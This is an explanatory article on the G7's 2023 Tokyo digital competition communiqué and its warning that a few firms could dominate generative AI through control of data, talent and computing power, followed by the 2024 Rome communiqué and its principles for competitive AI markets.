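# The G7 Tokyo Digital Competition Communiqué of 2023 and its warning on generative AI

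## Who issued the Tokyo communiqué, and what kind of document is it?

Officials of the Group of Seven (G7) adopted the Tokyo communiqué, formally titled the *Digital Competition Communiqué* (2023), in Tokyo on 8 November 2023. It is a joint statement on competition in digital markets. The G7 is a forum in which Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with the European Union, discuss economic and other policy. Most of the communiqué's 18 paragraphs deal with digital markets in general, but a few in the middle deal with generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content after training on very large amounts of data. In those paragraphs, the officials warned that a handful of firms could come to dominate the technology. The G7 issued a second communiqué, wholly about AI, in Rome in October 2024.

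Competition authorities and policymakers took part in the meeting. Competition authorities enforce competition law, which Americans call antitrust law. Policymakers, in G7 usage, are the government departments that write competition and digital-market rules. The hosts were the Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC), the country's competition authority, and the Secretariat of the Headquarters for Digital Market Competition, a policy unit in Japan's Cabinet Secretariat.

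The text begins "We, G7 competition authorities and policymakers" and has no list of signatories. The G7's *Compendium of approaches to improving competition in digital markets* (2023), a survey of national practice published the same day, lists the authorities: the Competition Bureau (Canada), the Autorité de la concurrence (France), the Bundeskartellamt (Germany), the Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (Italy), the JFTC, the Competition and Markets Authority or CMA (United Kingdom), the European Commission's Directorate-General for Competition and, for the United States, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

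It is less clear which policymakers took part. A UK government notice for the Japan Fair Trade Commission's 2023 compendium lists the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the Department for Business and Trade as attending alongside the CMA. The US Department of Justice's press release, *Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission Meet with G7 Enforcement Partners* (2023), mentions only the two American enforcement agencies. The delegations also differed in rank. Benoît Coeuré, president of the French authority, attended in person, while the Justice Department sent the chief of staff of its Antitrust Division.

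### What competition law covers

Competition law starts from market power, which is a firm's ability to raise prices or lower quality without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable. Having this power is legal, but a firm with a great deal of it, known as a "dominant" firm, breaks the law if it uses its position to shut out rivals or exploit customers. Europeans call this abuse of dominance, and American law has a roughly similar offence called monopolization. In one example from the G7 compendium, the Italian authority fined Amazon €1.13 billion for using its dominance in online marketplace services to steer sellers towards its own logistics service.

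The other main power is merger control, which lets authorities examine takeovers and block them or attach conditions. Companies usually have to report a deal only if the firms' turnover exceeds a set threshold, so the purchase of a promising start-up with almost no turnover may go unreported. The FTC once studied 616 acquisitions that five large technology firms had completed without prior review. Competition lawyers call it a "killer acquisition" when an established firm, or incumbent, buys a young company to stop it from becoming a rival.

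Digital markets worry the authorities because several of their features create barriers to entry, which make it hard for newcomers to compete. The most important of these features are network effects, which exist when a service becomes more valuable as more people use it. Some are direct, as when people join a social network because their friends are on it. Others run between two groups, as when consumers prefer a phone operating system with many apps and developers write apps for the system with many consumers. A newcomer therefore has to win over a large number of users before its product is worth much to any of them. The leader's advantage grows with its lead, so a market with several rivals can move quickly to one or a few winners, which economists call tipping. Network effects benefit users and give firms a reason to compete hard for early customers, but they also make the eventual winner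 difficult to dislodge.

Tipping makes timing important. In an ordinary abuse case, the authority investigates past conduct, usually has to define the market and establish dominance, and then defends its decision in court. The process can take years. The authorities conceded in the compendium that many of their investigations of the most powerful digital firms had "not sufficiently restored competition".

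Several governments have instead chosen ex-ante regulation. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines this in its *Analytical note on the G7 inventory of new rules for digital markets* (2023) as explicit obligations that apply before any investigation of specific past conduct. Such rules bind only firms that meet certain criteria. The European Union's Digital Markets Act calls these firms "gatekeepers", and Britain's planned regime would give them "strategic market status". A regulator can designate a firm without first defining a market in the traditional way, and the firm need not be dominant in the legal sense.

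### From Paris in 2019 to Tokyo in 2023

Isabelle de Silva (2019), then head of the French competition authority, told the G7 finance ministers in her speech *Sommet des ministres des finances du G7* that competition had not been on the group's agenda until France proposed it for its own presidency. She had spent months negotiating a text with the other G7 competition agencies. The agencies adopted it in Paris on 5 June 2019 as the "Common Understanding on Competition and the Digital Economy".

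The Common Understanding held that recent cases had shown competition law to be flexible enough, in general, to deal with anticompetitive conduct online. It asked for the means to study new business models and cautioned governments that regulation could raise the cost of entry and entrench incumbents. De Silva acknowledged that the agencies might differ over particular digital issues, but told the ministers that they shared "the same diagnosis".

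Under the British presidency of 2021, the heads of the authorities met in London and published the first edition of the compendium. The law firm Freshfields noted in *Tackling the global challenges of digital markets* that, in contrast to 2019, the authorities now reported a growing consensus that they needed additional powers. The policymakers held their own discussions, and in December they published a short paper, the G7 *shared policy objectives for competition in digital markets* (2021). They described digital markets as particularly prone to tip in favour of a dominant incumbent, and called for a "proactive approach", with regulators able to act early and attentive to "next-generation technology". The paper does not mention AI, but it contains much of the reasoning that the G7 later applied to AI.

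In 2022 the Bundeskartellamt and Germany's federal economics ministry continued the series with a summit in Berlin. On 30 April 2023, the G7's digital and technology ministers called the Tokyo meeting. In their G7 *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), they planned a summit that autumn for competition authorities and policymakers, and a contact group for the two to exchange information during the year.

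The ministers also discussed generative AI in April, although it was not the reason for the summit. In a separate part of the declaration, they proposed future G7 talks on governance, copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use, but not competition. The talks became the Hiroshima AI Process, which had produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI developers by October, according to a law-firm summary on LexBlog. The declaration's passage on digital competition does not mention AI. The competition officials brought the two subjects together between April and November.

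The competition authorities and government departments met jointly for a practical reason. An authority can apply only existing law. If its cases reveal a gap, a government department usually has to draft the new rule, and the department needs the authority to explain what went wrong. In Japan, for example, the JFTC had finished a study of mobile operating systems and app distribution in February 2023 by proposing new ex-ante rules, which others in government would have to write. In the Tokyo communiqué, the officials explained the joint format in words taken almost unchanged from the April declaration, saying that it was "increasingly important" both to use existing enforcement tools and to develop new rules.

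The division between the two groups is not perfectly clear. Germany gave its new powers over large digital firms to its existing competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, whereas in Japan a ministry enforces the law on digital platform transparency. A joint summit at least brought together everyone who might have to act.

### Legal standing

The communiqué is not legally binding, since it is not a treaty and the G7 cannot make law. It sets no penalties and creates no supervisory body, and its only dated plan is to prepare another summit under Italy's presidency in 2024. Most of its undertakings are to continue sharing knowledge and building expertise. The strongest one refers to the participants' commitments to take "timely, relevant, and appropriate enforcement and regulatory action" in their own economies. They promised new regulatory frameworks only "to the extent necessary", which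 each government decides for itself.

The communiqué also created no new powers. In paragraph 13, the officials asserted that current competition law applies to AI and that their agencies "have the legal authority" to deal with harm to competition that AI causes. This described powers the agencies believed they already had under national or EU law. No authority could fine an AI company for ignoring the communiqué; it would have to prove in its own courts that the company had breached the authority's own statute.

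Nothing in the communiqué prevents the authorities at the Tokyo summit from reaching different decisions about the same AI company, as two of them had over Microsoft's plan to buy the games publisher Activision Blizzard. In April 2023 the CMA concluded that the deal would probably harm competition in cloud gaming in the United Kingdom, and it later prohibited the purchase. The European Commission, which was worried about the same market, approved the deal in May, subject to conditions. Microsoft then offered the CMA a restructured version that left out most of Activision's cloud streaming rights, and the CMA consented on 13 October, less than a month before the summit.

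A text of this kind can coordinate expectations. Companies learn from it which conduct the authorities are likely to examine, and an official who wants to open an inquiry at home can cite a position that the other G7 members share. These effects are modest and difficult to measure.

### The papers published with it

Two longer documents accompanied the communiqué. The JFTC prepared the 2023 edition of the compendium from the contributions of thirteen authorities: the nine G7 authorities and those of Australia, India, South Africa and South Korea, which Britain had invited as guests in 2021. The four guests are not parties to the communiqué. Each authority reported on its cases, changes in staffing and organisation, legal reforms, and work that overlapped with other fields such as privacy. The cases described in the common chapters mainly concern digital advertising, data and algorithms, app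 stores, online marketplaces and mergers. The compendium mentions generative AI as one of several "new complex issues", alongside cloud computing and algorithms, and as an example of how much firms depend on data. Overall, it suggests that AI was still a small part of the authorities' work in 2023.

The other document was the "G7 inventory of new rules for digital markets", which the OECD compiled and Japan published with the analytical note. It compares ex-ante laws and proposals as they stood in September 2023 across 9 categories and 44 sub-categories, according to the OECD's *Digital economy, innovation and competition*. The categories include which firms a law covers, what those firms must do, and who enforces it.

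The entries were at different stages. The EU, Germany and Japan had laws in force. Britain had a bill before Parliament, and the American entries were two Senate bills that had got as far as the Judiciary Committee's report. Canada had no entry, but the OECD included proposals from South Korea and Brazil. The officials in Tokyo therefore had quite unequal sets of tools when they spoke of using "the full range of regulatory tools".

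### How early was the warning?

The Tokyo communiqué came less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the Autorité de la concurrence (2023), this was the first time the G7 authorities had adopted a common position on the risks to competition from generative AI. The claim is correct for a joint position, but individual authorities had raised the same concerns months earlier.

The CMA had already opened a review of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and similar products, with its paper *AI Foundation Models* (2023), published on 4 May. It proposed to examine whether newcomers could obtain data, computing power, skilled staff and funding, and raised the possibility that a few large companies would control models that other businesses needed.

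The FTC followed on 29 June with a staff note, *Generative AI Raises Competition Concerns*. The staff identified data, talent and computing power as the essential inputs, and explained how a firm that controlled them might tie its AI products to its established ones, favour its own services or buy up young rivals. Several of the note's phrases recur in the communiqué with small changes. The FTC staff wrote that unfair methods of competition can "distort the rate and direction of innovation"; in the communiqué, consolidated power can "stifle the rate and distort the path of innovation". Judging by the wording, the drafters very probably consulted the FTC note. They left out its more specific material, including a discussion of open-source models and any mention of companies by name.

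The British contribution is just as visible in the communiqué's wording. On 18 September, the CMA published its first report on foundation models after engaging with more than 70 developers, businesses, academics and others. It proposed seven principles for the market, including continued access to key inputs and freedom to switch between models. In the CMA's press release, *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers* (2023), chief executive Sarah Cardell spoke of a risk that AI would be "dominated by a few players who exert market power". The officials in Tokyo used similar words, writing of AI becoming "dominated by a few players with the market power" to prevent its full benefits from being realised.

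None of these bodies claimed that the harm had already happened. The law firm Sidley noted in *AI Foundation Models* that the CMA had found significant competition and innovation among developers, and Cooley's *UK Antitrust Regulator Outlines Guiding Principles for AI Foundation Model Market* (2023) observed that the CMA's report identified no current competition concerns. Andreas Mundt, president of the Bundeskartellamt, took a similar view on the day of the summit. In the Bundeskartellamt's *G7 competition summit in Tokyo* (2023), he pointed to promising models from smaller start-ups, and added that large digital companies could increasingly benefit from the data and computing power they already had.

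## What did it say about competition in generative AI?

The Communiqué discusses AI in paragraphs 10 to 13, after covering digital markets in general (paragraphs 3 to 6) and emerging technologies (7 to 9). The first two paragraphs recall the plan for the summit and the G7 texts of 2019 and 2021, and the last five set out plans for cooperation.

### From digital markets to AI

In paragraph 3, the G7 officials named four features that can make digital markets prone to tipping: network effects, economies of scale (costs per user that fall as a firm grows), digital ecosystems (families of linked products) and large accumulations of data. They committed to act in such markets against practices that shut out rivals or exploit customers, and against killer acquisitions. Enforcement "must occur within a meaningful timeframe", they wrote, before a firm becomes entrenched, but they did not say how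 long that was. Paragraph 6 covers staffing and research, such as hiring technologists, setting up specialist units and running market inquiries.

Generative AI first appears in paragraph 7, alongside blockchain (the shared digital ledgers behind cryptocurrencies) and the metaverse (immersive virtual worlds). The officials thought such technologies could make markets more or less competitive. They argued for acting early, saying that a young market can tip quickly, that a merger or exclusionary conduct can decide who wins it, and that the winner then controls how the technology develops. Inaction can therefore be "especially costly". Customers may pay too much for today's products and may never see the products that excluded firms would have made.

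The communiqué gave much less space to the opposite risk, that early intervention could block something useful. It came closest in paragraph 8, which promised "proportionate action based on rigorous analysis". That paragraph also described "horizon scanning", which means looking for early signs that a market might tip or become harder to enter. The methods are desk research, market surveys and conversations with interested parties. The communiqué did not list the signs to look for.

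### Access to data, staff and computing power

The AI passage opens with the technology's benefits, then mentions "possible competition concerns" alongside disinformation, intellectual property and privacy. The simplest competition concern, in paragraph 11, is that newcomers may be unable to get what they need to develop large AI models: massive amounts of data, skilled engineers and researchers, and a great deal of computing power. If they cannot get one of these, fewer firms develop models and applications, innovation slows and consumers lose out.

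The officials did not explain why newcomers might lack data, skilled engineers or computing power, but FTC staff had done so in June. Established companies have years of data from their own users, and data in fields such as health care and finance is hard for others to collect. Skilled engineers are scarce, and some have contracts that stop them from joining a competitor. New developers usually rent computing power from one of a few cloud companies, which were reportedly rationing it in 2023 because of a chip shortage. Adapting an existing model takes far less computing power than training a new one, so this barrier is highest for firms that want to build their own.

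These problems can arise without anyone misbehaving. A chip shortage can keep a start-up out of the market as effectively as a hostile supplier can, and competition law offers little help against a shortage. The list of inputs leaves out money, which the CMA had included in its review that May. The officials wrote that massive amounts of data were "currently" necessary, allowing that this could change.

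### Tying, bundling, exclusive dealing and self-preferencing

According to paragraph 12, incumbents that control the inputs or "adjacent markets" such as office software or internet search could harm rivals through four kinds of deliberate conduct.

Tying means selling one product only to customers who also buy another, and bundling means selling several products as a single package. A company whose office software already includes an AI assistant has little reason to pay a start-up for another. But these practices don't always harm competition. The OECD explained in *Abuse of Dominance in Digital Markets* (2020) that Chicago school economists saw no reason for a monopolist to shut rivals out of a second market in this way, since it could already collect its full profit on the first product. Later research found exceptions, including markets with strong network effects or high barriers to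 entry. An authority also has to show that two separate products exist, which is difficult when the assistant is a button inside a word processor.

The Department of Justice's *Exclusive Dealing* defines exclusive dealing as an arrangement in which one firm will deal with another only if the other deals exclusively with it or buys a large share of its requirements from it. According to the FTC, such contracts are common and generally lawful, partly because they encourage a dealer to specialise in one manufacturer's products. They become a problem when a dominant firm uses them to secure so much of an input that its rivals must pay more for the remainder or go without. A model developer with exclusive rights to most available AI chips would put its rivals in that position.

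Self-preferencing means favouring one's own products on a service that competitors also depend on. The G7 authorities have not always agreed about it. The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for placing its own shopping service above rival services in its search results. The FTC had examined how Google ranked its results, but closed the investigation because it thought Google's changes might simply have improved the product. More recently, the American judge Amit Mehta refused to bar Google from favouring its Gemini AI system in its Chrome browser, reasoning that firms in this market competed by promoting their own AI. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that is sceptical of much intervention in technology markets, quoted the ruling in comments to the French competition authority in 2026.

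### A hypothetical cloud provider

An invented example shows how one firm's control of an input could hurt a rival. CloudCo rents out computing power and also sells an AI assistant based on its own model. ModelCo, a start-up, sells a competing assistant and rents its computing power from CloudCo. Each firm has 100 customers, who each pay $100 a month. The computing power for one customer costs CloudCo $40 a month to provide, and CloudCo rents it to ModelCo for $60. Each firm's other costs are $25 a month per customer.

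ModelCo therefore earns $15 a month per customer. CloudCo earns $35 on each of its own customers and another $20 in rent on each of ModelCo's, for a total of $5,500 a month.

Now CloudCo raises the rent to $70 and cuts the price of its assistant to $90. ModelCo has to match the new price to keep its customers, and loses $5 a month on each. CloudCo still earns $5,500, because the extra rent makes up for the lower price. When ModelCo closes and its customers move to CloudCo, CloudCo can raise the price back to $100 and earn $7,000.

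Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze. ModelCo failed even though it was as efficient as CloudCo, with the same other costs. One test the OECD describes is whether the supplier's own business would survive on the terms it offers rivals. CloudCo's assistant would not, because it too would lose $5 per customer if it paid $70 in rent.

But if another cloud company will rent to ModelCo for $60, ModelCo moves there, earns $5 per customer even at the lower price, and stays in business. CloudCo loses its tenant and earns only $2,500 a month. The squeeze works only if ModelCo can't rent elsewhere or if moving would cost it too much.

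CloudCo could also keep the rent the same and give its own assistant priority access to the newest chips, so that ModelCo's answers arrive more slowly. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) describes a similar problem at the next stage of the supply chain, where applications depend on another company's model. Outsiders cannot easily see whose requests the provider handles first, and the provider can attribute any difference to capacity or safety. A companion paper with the same main title, *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), works out mathematically when such treatment is profitable. It assumes a single dominant provider, but three large companies were selling model access to businesses by April 2026, so it applies only loosely to the current market.

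The law on this conduct also varies within the G7. In 2020 the OECD noted that the EU considered margin-squeeze cases based on a supplier's discrimination against its rivals, but the United States did not. The same contract could therefore cause CloudCo legal trouble in the EU but not in the United States.

### Deals, feedback loops and pricing tools

The G7 officials added that incumbents could use acquisitions or partnerships to make such conduct easier or to strengthen their market power. CloudCo might buy ModelCo outright or form a partnership, meaning an investment, cloud, licensing or hiring deal that stops short of a takeover. If CloudCo invested in ModelCo on condition that ModelCo rented computing power from nobody else, ModelCo would remain a separate company but could no longer protect itself from such conduct by switching to another provider.

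The communiqué next cites data and network effects, which "could create barriers to entry". According to FTC staff, a model that has interacted with more people over a longer time can give better answers, which attract more people. A newcomer starts without that experience. ICLE objects that this effect is weaker than the network effect in social media, because someone who uses a chatbot gains little from the presence of other users. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes another advantage for incumbents. A business that builds on one model learns how to test it, prompt it and fit it into its own systems, and much of that knowledge is useful only for models of the same family. Staying then becomes cheaper than switching, unless the business can reuse published tools and settings with a competitor's model. The G7 officials did not discuss these distinctions. They assumed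 that "the network effects of AI markets" exist and treated only the consequences as uncertain.

The last sentence of paragraph 12 is about companies in any industry that use AI. Pricing tools might help them collude. Several competitors could give their data to the same software, which then recommends similar price increases to all of them. Alternatively, each could use its own software, and the programs could separately learn that price cuts are not worthwhile because competitors match them at once. The first case may resemble an ordinary cartel with a software supplier in the middle. The second is harder to prosecute, since the law against collusion generally depends on some form of agreement or coordination. The officials also mentioned tools that "unfairly raise prices", which would not require collusion, but they did not explain what would make an increase unfair.

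### Assertions, possibilities and omissions

The AI passage presents nearly every harm as a possibility. A lack of inputs "may inhibit" competition, incumbents "could harm rivals", and there is a "risk" that pricing tools could facilitate collusion. The officials were definite about what developers need to build large models and, in paragraph 13, about the reach of existing competition law, which the FTC also stressed in its own announcement. They were more tentative about new laws specific to AI, which "may complement" the existing powers. One law-firm summary on JD Supra overstated this position by reporting that the policymakers would support such laws.

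The G7 officials also qualified their confidence in existing law in paragraph 16, where they wrote that they needed "further discussions" on how current and new tools could deal with AI "adequately". An authority can have the legal power to act against a practice but lack a tool that works fast enough or fits the facts.

In the other closing paragraphs, which are more routine, the officials encouraged competition authorities to work with privacy, consumer protection and cyber security regulators, and observed that the same digital businesses raise similar problems in many countries. The last two contain the plans for sharing knowledge and for the 2024 summit.

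The text names no company, but within two days Asia News Network (2023) identified Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the large cloud providers on which AI start-ups rely. The officials cited no evidence, such as market shares, prices or examples of a developer who could not obtain computing power. They set no deadline for action on AI and did not define when control of an input becomes excessive or how many firms count as "a few players". It is therefore hard to tell from the text alone whether its warning has come true.

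### Has control of the inputs closed the market?

Critics of the warning argue that newcomers obtained the inputs anyway, often with help from the incumbents. ICLE points to OpenAI and Anthropic, two young companies that overtook much larger ones. OpenAI's ChatGPT had roughly 86% of worldwide chatbot traffic between April 2024 and March 2025. Meta AI had about 0.2%, even though Meta had built it into widely used services such as WhatsApp. Its share was still below 1% in January 2026. Meta should have done much better if data and distribution decided the outcome.

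The most persuasive evidence for this view comes from the OECD, which is otherwise rather worried about AI markets. In a 2026 policy brief, it counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Over the same period, the number of active models rose from 22 to 453, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. The number of developers offering the best performance at a given price grew from two to eight in three years, and the newcomers included both American and Chinese developers. A model typically remained among the best for its price for only a few months.

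ICLE's *AI Partnerships and Competition* argues that partnerships give start-ups the capital, infrastructure and distribution they need to grow. Amazon, for example, began investing in Anthropic in 2023 and had put in about $8 billion by early 2026, according to Fortune (2026). It has since added $5 billion and committed up to $20 billion more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the company's stock-market filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. A developer with that much money is in a far better position than ModelCo. It can also choose among suppliers. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* notes that Anthropic deliberately spreads its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others.

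The reply is that these challengers still depend on their competitors. In January 2025, FTC staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. All three cloud companies also develop their own AI models, as CloudCo does. The developers had promised to spend billions of dollars on their partners' cloud services, and more than one agreement restricted their dealings with other companies. Switching between specialised chips could take a long time. The cloud companies also received confidential information about their partners' technology, customers and revenue, which they could use to improve competing products. An employee of one cloud company complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding scarce chips. That is a problem for developers without a partnership, even if the partners are doing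 well.

Much of the money also flows back. Fortune reported that Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years. In October 2026, Mowshowitz put its computing commitments to all suppliers at roughly $800 billion. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company owes these sums while its customers can leave at any time. If demand slows, its margins will come under heavy pressure.

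The FTC staff described what the cloud companies could do with their position, but did not find that any of them had shut out a rival. They acknowledged that their study was too narrow for a full economic or legal analysis. Ownership may also give the partners less influence than the size of their investments suggests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares without ordinary voting rights, held mainly by "strategic business partners". Such shares limit an investor's say as a shareholder, but they do not change the terms of a cloud contract.

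Specialists now tend to distinguish competition among models from competition in the inputs they need, such as cloud computing and chips. CERRE's *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), from a European think tank on regulation, suggested that "sustainable and intense competition" was possible, but warned of remaining chokepoints such as access to a user's own history with a service. The OECD brief's figures on models are encouraging, but its figures on inputs are much less so. Three companies held 74% of the world cloud market in 2023, and Nvidia held 90% of the market for graphics processing units, the chips most widely used for AI. The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. Delegates and experts at a December 2025 meeting, summarised in the OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable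 on Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2026), observed that access to computing power had become a central source of competitive advantage. They saw benefits in partnerships, including steadier supply and better returns on research, but also a risk that partners would restrict or delay access for others.

Even the turnover among leading products can be read in more than one way. ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic had fallen to roughly 65% by January 2026, which ICLE takes as a sign that no company's lead is secure. But ICLE attributes much of the pressure to Gemini, which is owned by Google, an incumbent with its own cloud business and search engine.

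The record since 2023 is strong evidence against the simplest version of the Tokyo warning, that newcomers cannot obtain the inputs at all. It is less informative about cases like the CloudCo example, where a newcomer obtains them from a competitor that sets the terms. Testing that version would require examining the contracts, and most of their terms are confidential (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026).

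## How did the 2024 Rome communiqué build on it?

In March 2024, the G7's industry, technology and digital ministers agreed a *Ministerial Declaration* (2024) in Verona and Trento that supported a summit in Rome "with a particular focus on AI". The G7 officials in Tokyo had not said that the summit planned for Italy's presidency would be about AI, and a year earlier the ministers had treated AI and digital competition as separate subjects. The ministers also called on the competition authorities to prevent adverse effects "at an early stage". However, they softened the Tokyo communiqué's wording on new competition rules. The communiqué had called it increasingly important to "develop and implement" such rules, whereas the ministers wrote of "considering, developing, and implementing" them, "as appropriate", which commits a government to less.

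The competition authorities had meanwhile started a working group on AI. According to Canada's Competition Bureau (2024), the group looked into generative AI and algorithms and identified several major concerns, particularly about generative AI. This work led to a discussion paper, though the authorities describe its authorship differently. AGCM, the Italian authority that hosted the summit, reported in its press release *G7 Competition* that it had set up the group itself and brought a technical paper to Rome. The Bundeskartellamt's *G7 competition summit in Rome* (2024) credits the paper to all the participating authorities, and the Autorité de la concurrence (2024) called it a summary of the year's discussions among them. An analysis that all nine authorities had approved would carry more weight than a paper by the host. The communiqué is a safer guide to what they agreed on, because every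 delegation adopted it.

### The joint statement of July 2024

Some G7 authorities had already gone further by then. On 23 July 2024, the *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024) set out three risks and three principles for the market. Its four signatories were Margrethe Vestager for the European Commission, Sarah Cardell for the CMA, Jonathan Kanter for the US Department of Justice and Lina Khan for the FTC. The Canadian and Japanese authorities did not sign, nor did the national authorities of France, Germany and Italy, although the Commission also enforces EU competition law in those three countries.

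The signatories identified three risks: control of key inputs, the spread of existing market power into AI, and partnerships. They conceded that some partnerships may not harm competition and insisted that their decisions would remain "sovereign and independent". The CMA (2024) added that signing did not alter its merger reviews of Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI and Inflection or of Amazon's with Anthropic. This was a sensible precaution, since a decision is easier to challenge if the authority seems to have prejudged the case.

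The Rome communiqué repeats several phrases from the July text. Both warn that powerful firms could exploit "existing or emerging bottlenecks" and "entrench or extend" their power in neighbouring AI markets. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *International antitrust enforcers outline competition concerns in AI markets*, also observed that the communiqué mirrored many recent policy goals of the American agencies. Judging by the wording, the Rome summit largely extended to the whole G7 a position that officials in Brussels, London and Washington had already worked out.

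### What changed between Tokyo and Rome

AGCM's president, Roberto Rustichelli, chaired a closed meeting of 35 delegates at the agency's headquarters on 3 and 4 October 2024. They discussed enforcement and the discussion paper on the first day, and policy on the second, starting from an OECD paper on how ex-ante regulation and competition enforcement work together. The communiqué they adopted has 22 paragraphs, all about AI.

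| Subject | Tokyo, November 2023 | Rome, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Place of AI | One passage in a text on digital markets | The whole text |
| Key inputs | Data, skilled staff and computing power | The same, plus specialised chips and energy |
| Barriers to entry in AI | Control over data; network effects | Also high costs, economies of scale and scope, and data feedback loops |
| Partnerships | One clause, alongside acquisitions | Alliances, licensing and hiring that may avoid merger review |
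| Pricing tools | Collusion and unfair price rises | Also wages, sensitive information and surveillance pricing |
| Copyright, consumer protection and privacy | Copyright and privacy listed beside competition; consumer protection mentioned as a related field | Tied to a lack of competition |
| Principles for the market | None | Six |
| Binding duties | None | None |
| Companies named | None | None |

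The two new inputs matter because cloud companies need them too. CloudCo, the invented provider in the earlier example, owns data centres but has to buy chips and draw electricity from a grid. A shortage of either can hold back CloudCo as well as its tenants. The officials had concentrated in Tokyo on what a newcomer needs to build a model, but in Rome they considered the whole AI stack, from chips to applications, and noted that dominant platforms operate at several of its layers. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Key takeaways from the G7 Competition Summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), another law firm's analysis, counts foundation models as a key input for companies that build applications. Energy fits less easily into competition law, since planners and energy regulators usually deal with delays in connecting data centres to the grid.

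The concern about partnerships changed more. In Rome, the officials worried that incumbents were using alliances, licences and recruitment instead of takeovers. A large company can license a start-up's technology and hire most of its staff, which gives it much of what a takeover would without buying any shares. Norton Rose Fulbright considered the warning about "acquiring critical talent" new.

Microsoft's recruitment of a large team from the AI start-up Inflection had recently shown how such a deal could escape review. Several EU countries could not examine it under their own merger rules, so they asked the European Commission to do so. They withdrew their requests after the EU's Court of Justice ruled in another case, *Illumina/Grail*, that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves. The Inflection deal was the best-known one to escape EU review because of this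 gap in the rules, but the CMA reviewed it under British merger law and cleared it because it found no competition concerns.

Authorities in Europe were already looking for ways to close the gap. Norton Rose Fulbright described proposals to lower the thresholds for reporting a deal or to let an authority "call in" deals below them, as authorities in Italy, Denmark and Ireland already could. An authority can also challenge an unreported deal as an abuse of dominance or an anticompetitive agreement, but this is difficult without clear evidence of harm.

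The officials extended the Tokyo warning from prices to wages, since employers can use shared software to hold down pay just as sellers can use it to raise prices. They also warned that algorithms could pass sensitive information between competitors. Hogan Lovells linked these passages to a surge of American cases about pricing software, including the Justice Department's lawsuit against the property company RealPage. The officials stated that collusion "is still unlawful when it is carried out via an algorithm", but this leaves largely open how the law treats programs that learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the companies.

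Surveillance pricing is a different problem, in which a seller uses data about a person's characteristics and behaviour to set the price that person sees. A shop might charge $12 to a customer who always buys at once, and $10 for the same item to one who compares prices. The seller can do this without coordinating with competitors, so the law against collusion does not apply. Personalised pricing may be one source of the unfair increases that the officials mentioned in Tokyo but did not define. But it leaves some customers better off, and the officials objected only to "unfair" price discrimination.

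### Copyright, consumers and privacy

The Tokyo text had only listed intellectual property and privacy, but the officials in Rome argued that a lack of competition could make such problems worse. They made this argument most fully for copyright, as the law firm Mintz explained in *G7 Competition Authorities, Including DOJ and FTC, Release Joint Statement* (2024). AI developers train their systems on books, articles and art. If only a few developers buy such material, they have monopsony power, or market power as buyers, and can pay creators less than a competitive market would. A dominant developer could also secure works for itself and keep smaller developers from using them.

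These two concerns can require opposite remedies. Stronger rights to consent and payment help creators, but they also make training data more expensive, and large developers can afford it more easily than start-ups. The officials hoped for a competitive market in copyrighted material that would encourage people to create more of it, but they did not explain how the material would stay affordable for small developers.

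The officials' main worry for consumers was that AI systems would mislead them or steer their preferences. They also affirmed that developers must follow existing privacy law when they handle personal data. These concerns are less closely tied to competition, because a small company can mislead its customers or misuse their data as easily as a large one.

### The six principles

The Tokyo communiqué described harms but not what a healthy market would look like. In Rome, the officials adopted six principles for a healthy market. The July signatories had proposed fair dealing, interoperability and choice, and the CMA had published its own six principles in April 2024.

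Under the principle of fair competition, an incumbent should not use a dominant position to shut out rivals, exploit bottlenecks, deal unfairly or impede innovation, so CloudCo would have to stop squeezing ModelCo. Much of this is already law for dominant firms.

The principle of fair access and opportunity could require more. The officials called fair access to key inputs "necessary" at every layer of the stack. Taken literally, this would require CloudCo to rent chips to ModelCo on fair terms even when it wanted them for itself. Competition law requires a company to supply its rival only in limited circumstances, and the principle does not specify who would decide which terms are fair. Norton Rose Fulbright thought suppliers might even have to make some AI components, such as their training data, openly available.

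Choice means customers can pick from several kinds of product, including free public models, licensed models and proprietary systems. A company would have to avoid contracts or technical obstacles that trap its customers. Interoperability also supports choice by letting different systems work together. A business that had built its software around ModelCo's assistant should be able to connect another assistant, or use both, without starting again. The officials favoured open technical standards for this reason.

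Companies often answer that opening a system would expose private data or weaken its security. The officials promised to "closely scrutinize" such claims, in a sentence taken almost unchanged from the July statement. Scrutiny is reasonable because a company that could lose from interoperability has a motive to exaggerate the danger, but the claim may still be true, since some technical obstacles are real. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists safety controls and hardware optimisation among the things that can make a model hard to move. It also lists proprietary interfaces and licence terms, which are more clearly a company's own choice. The paper says that a right to move data is "largely formal" if the formats are incompatible or the transfer costs too much. An authority would therefore have to examine the engineering and the price as well as the contract.

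Companies have the least to do under the innovation principle. The Competition Bureau's plain-language version describes it as creating conditions that support new ideas, technologies and business models, which is mostly a task for governments.

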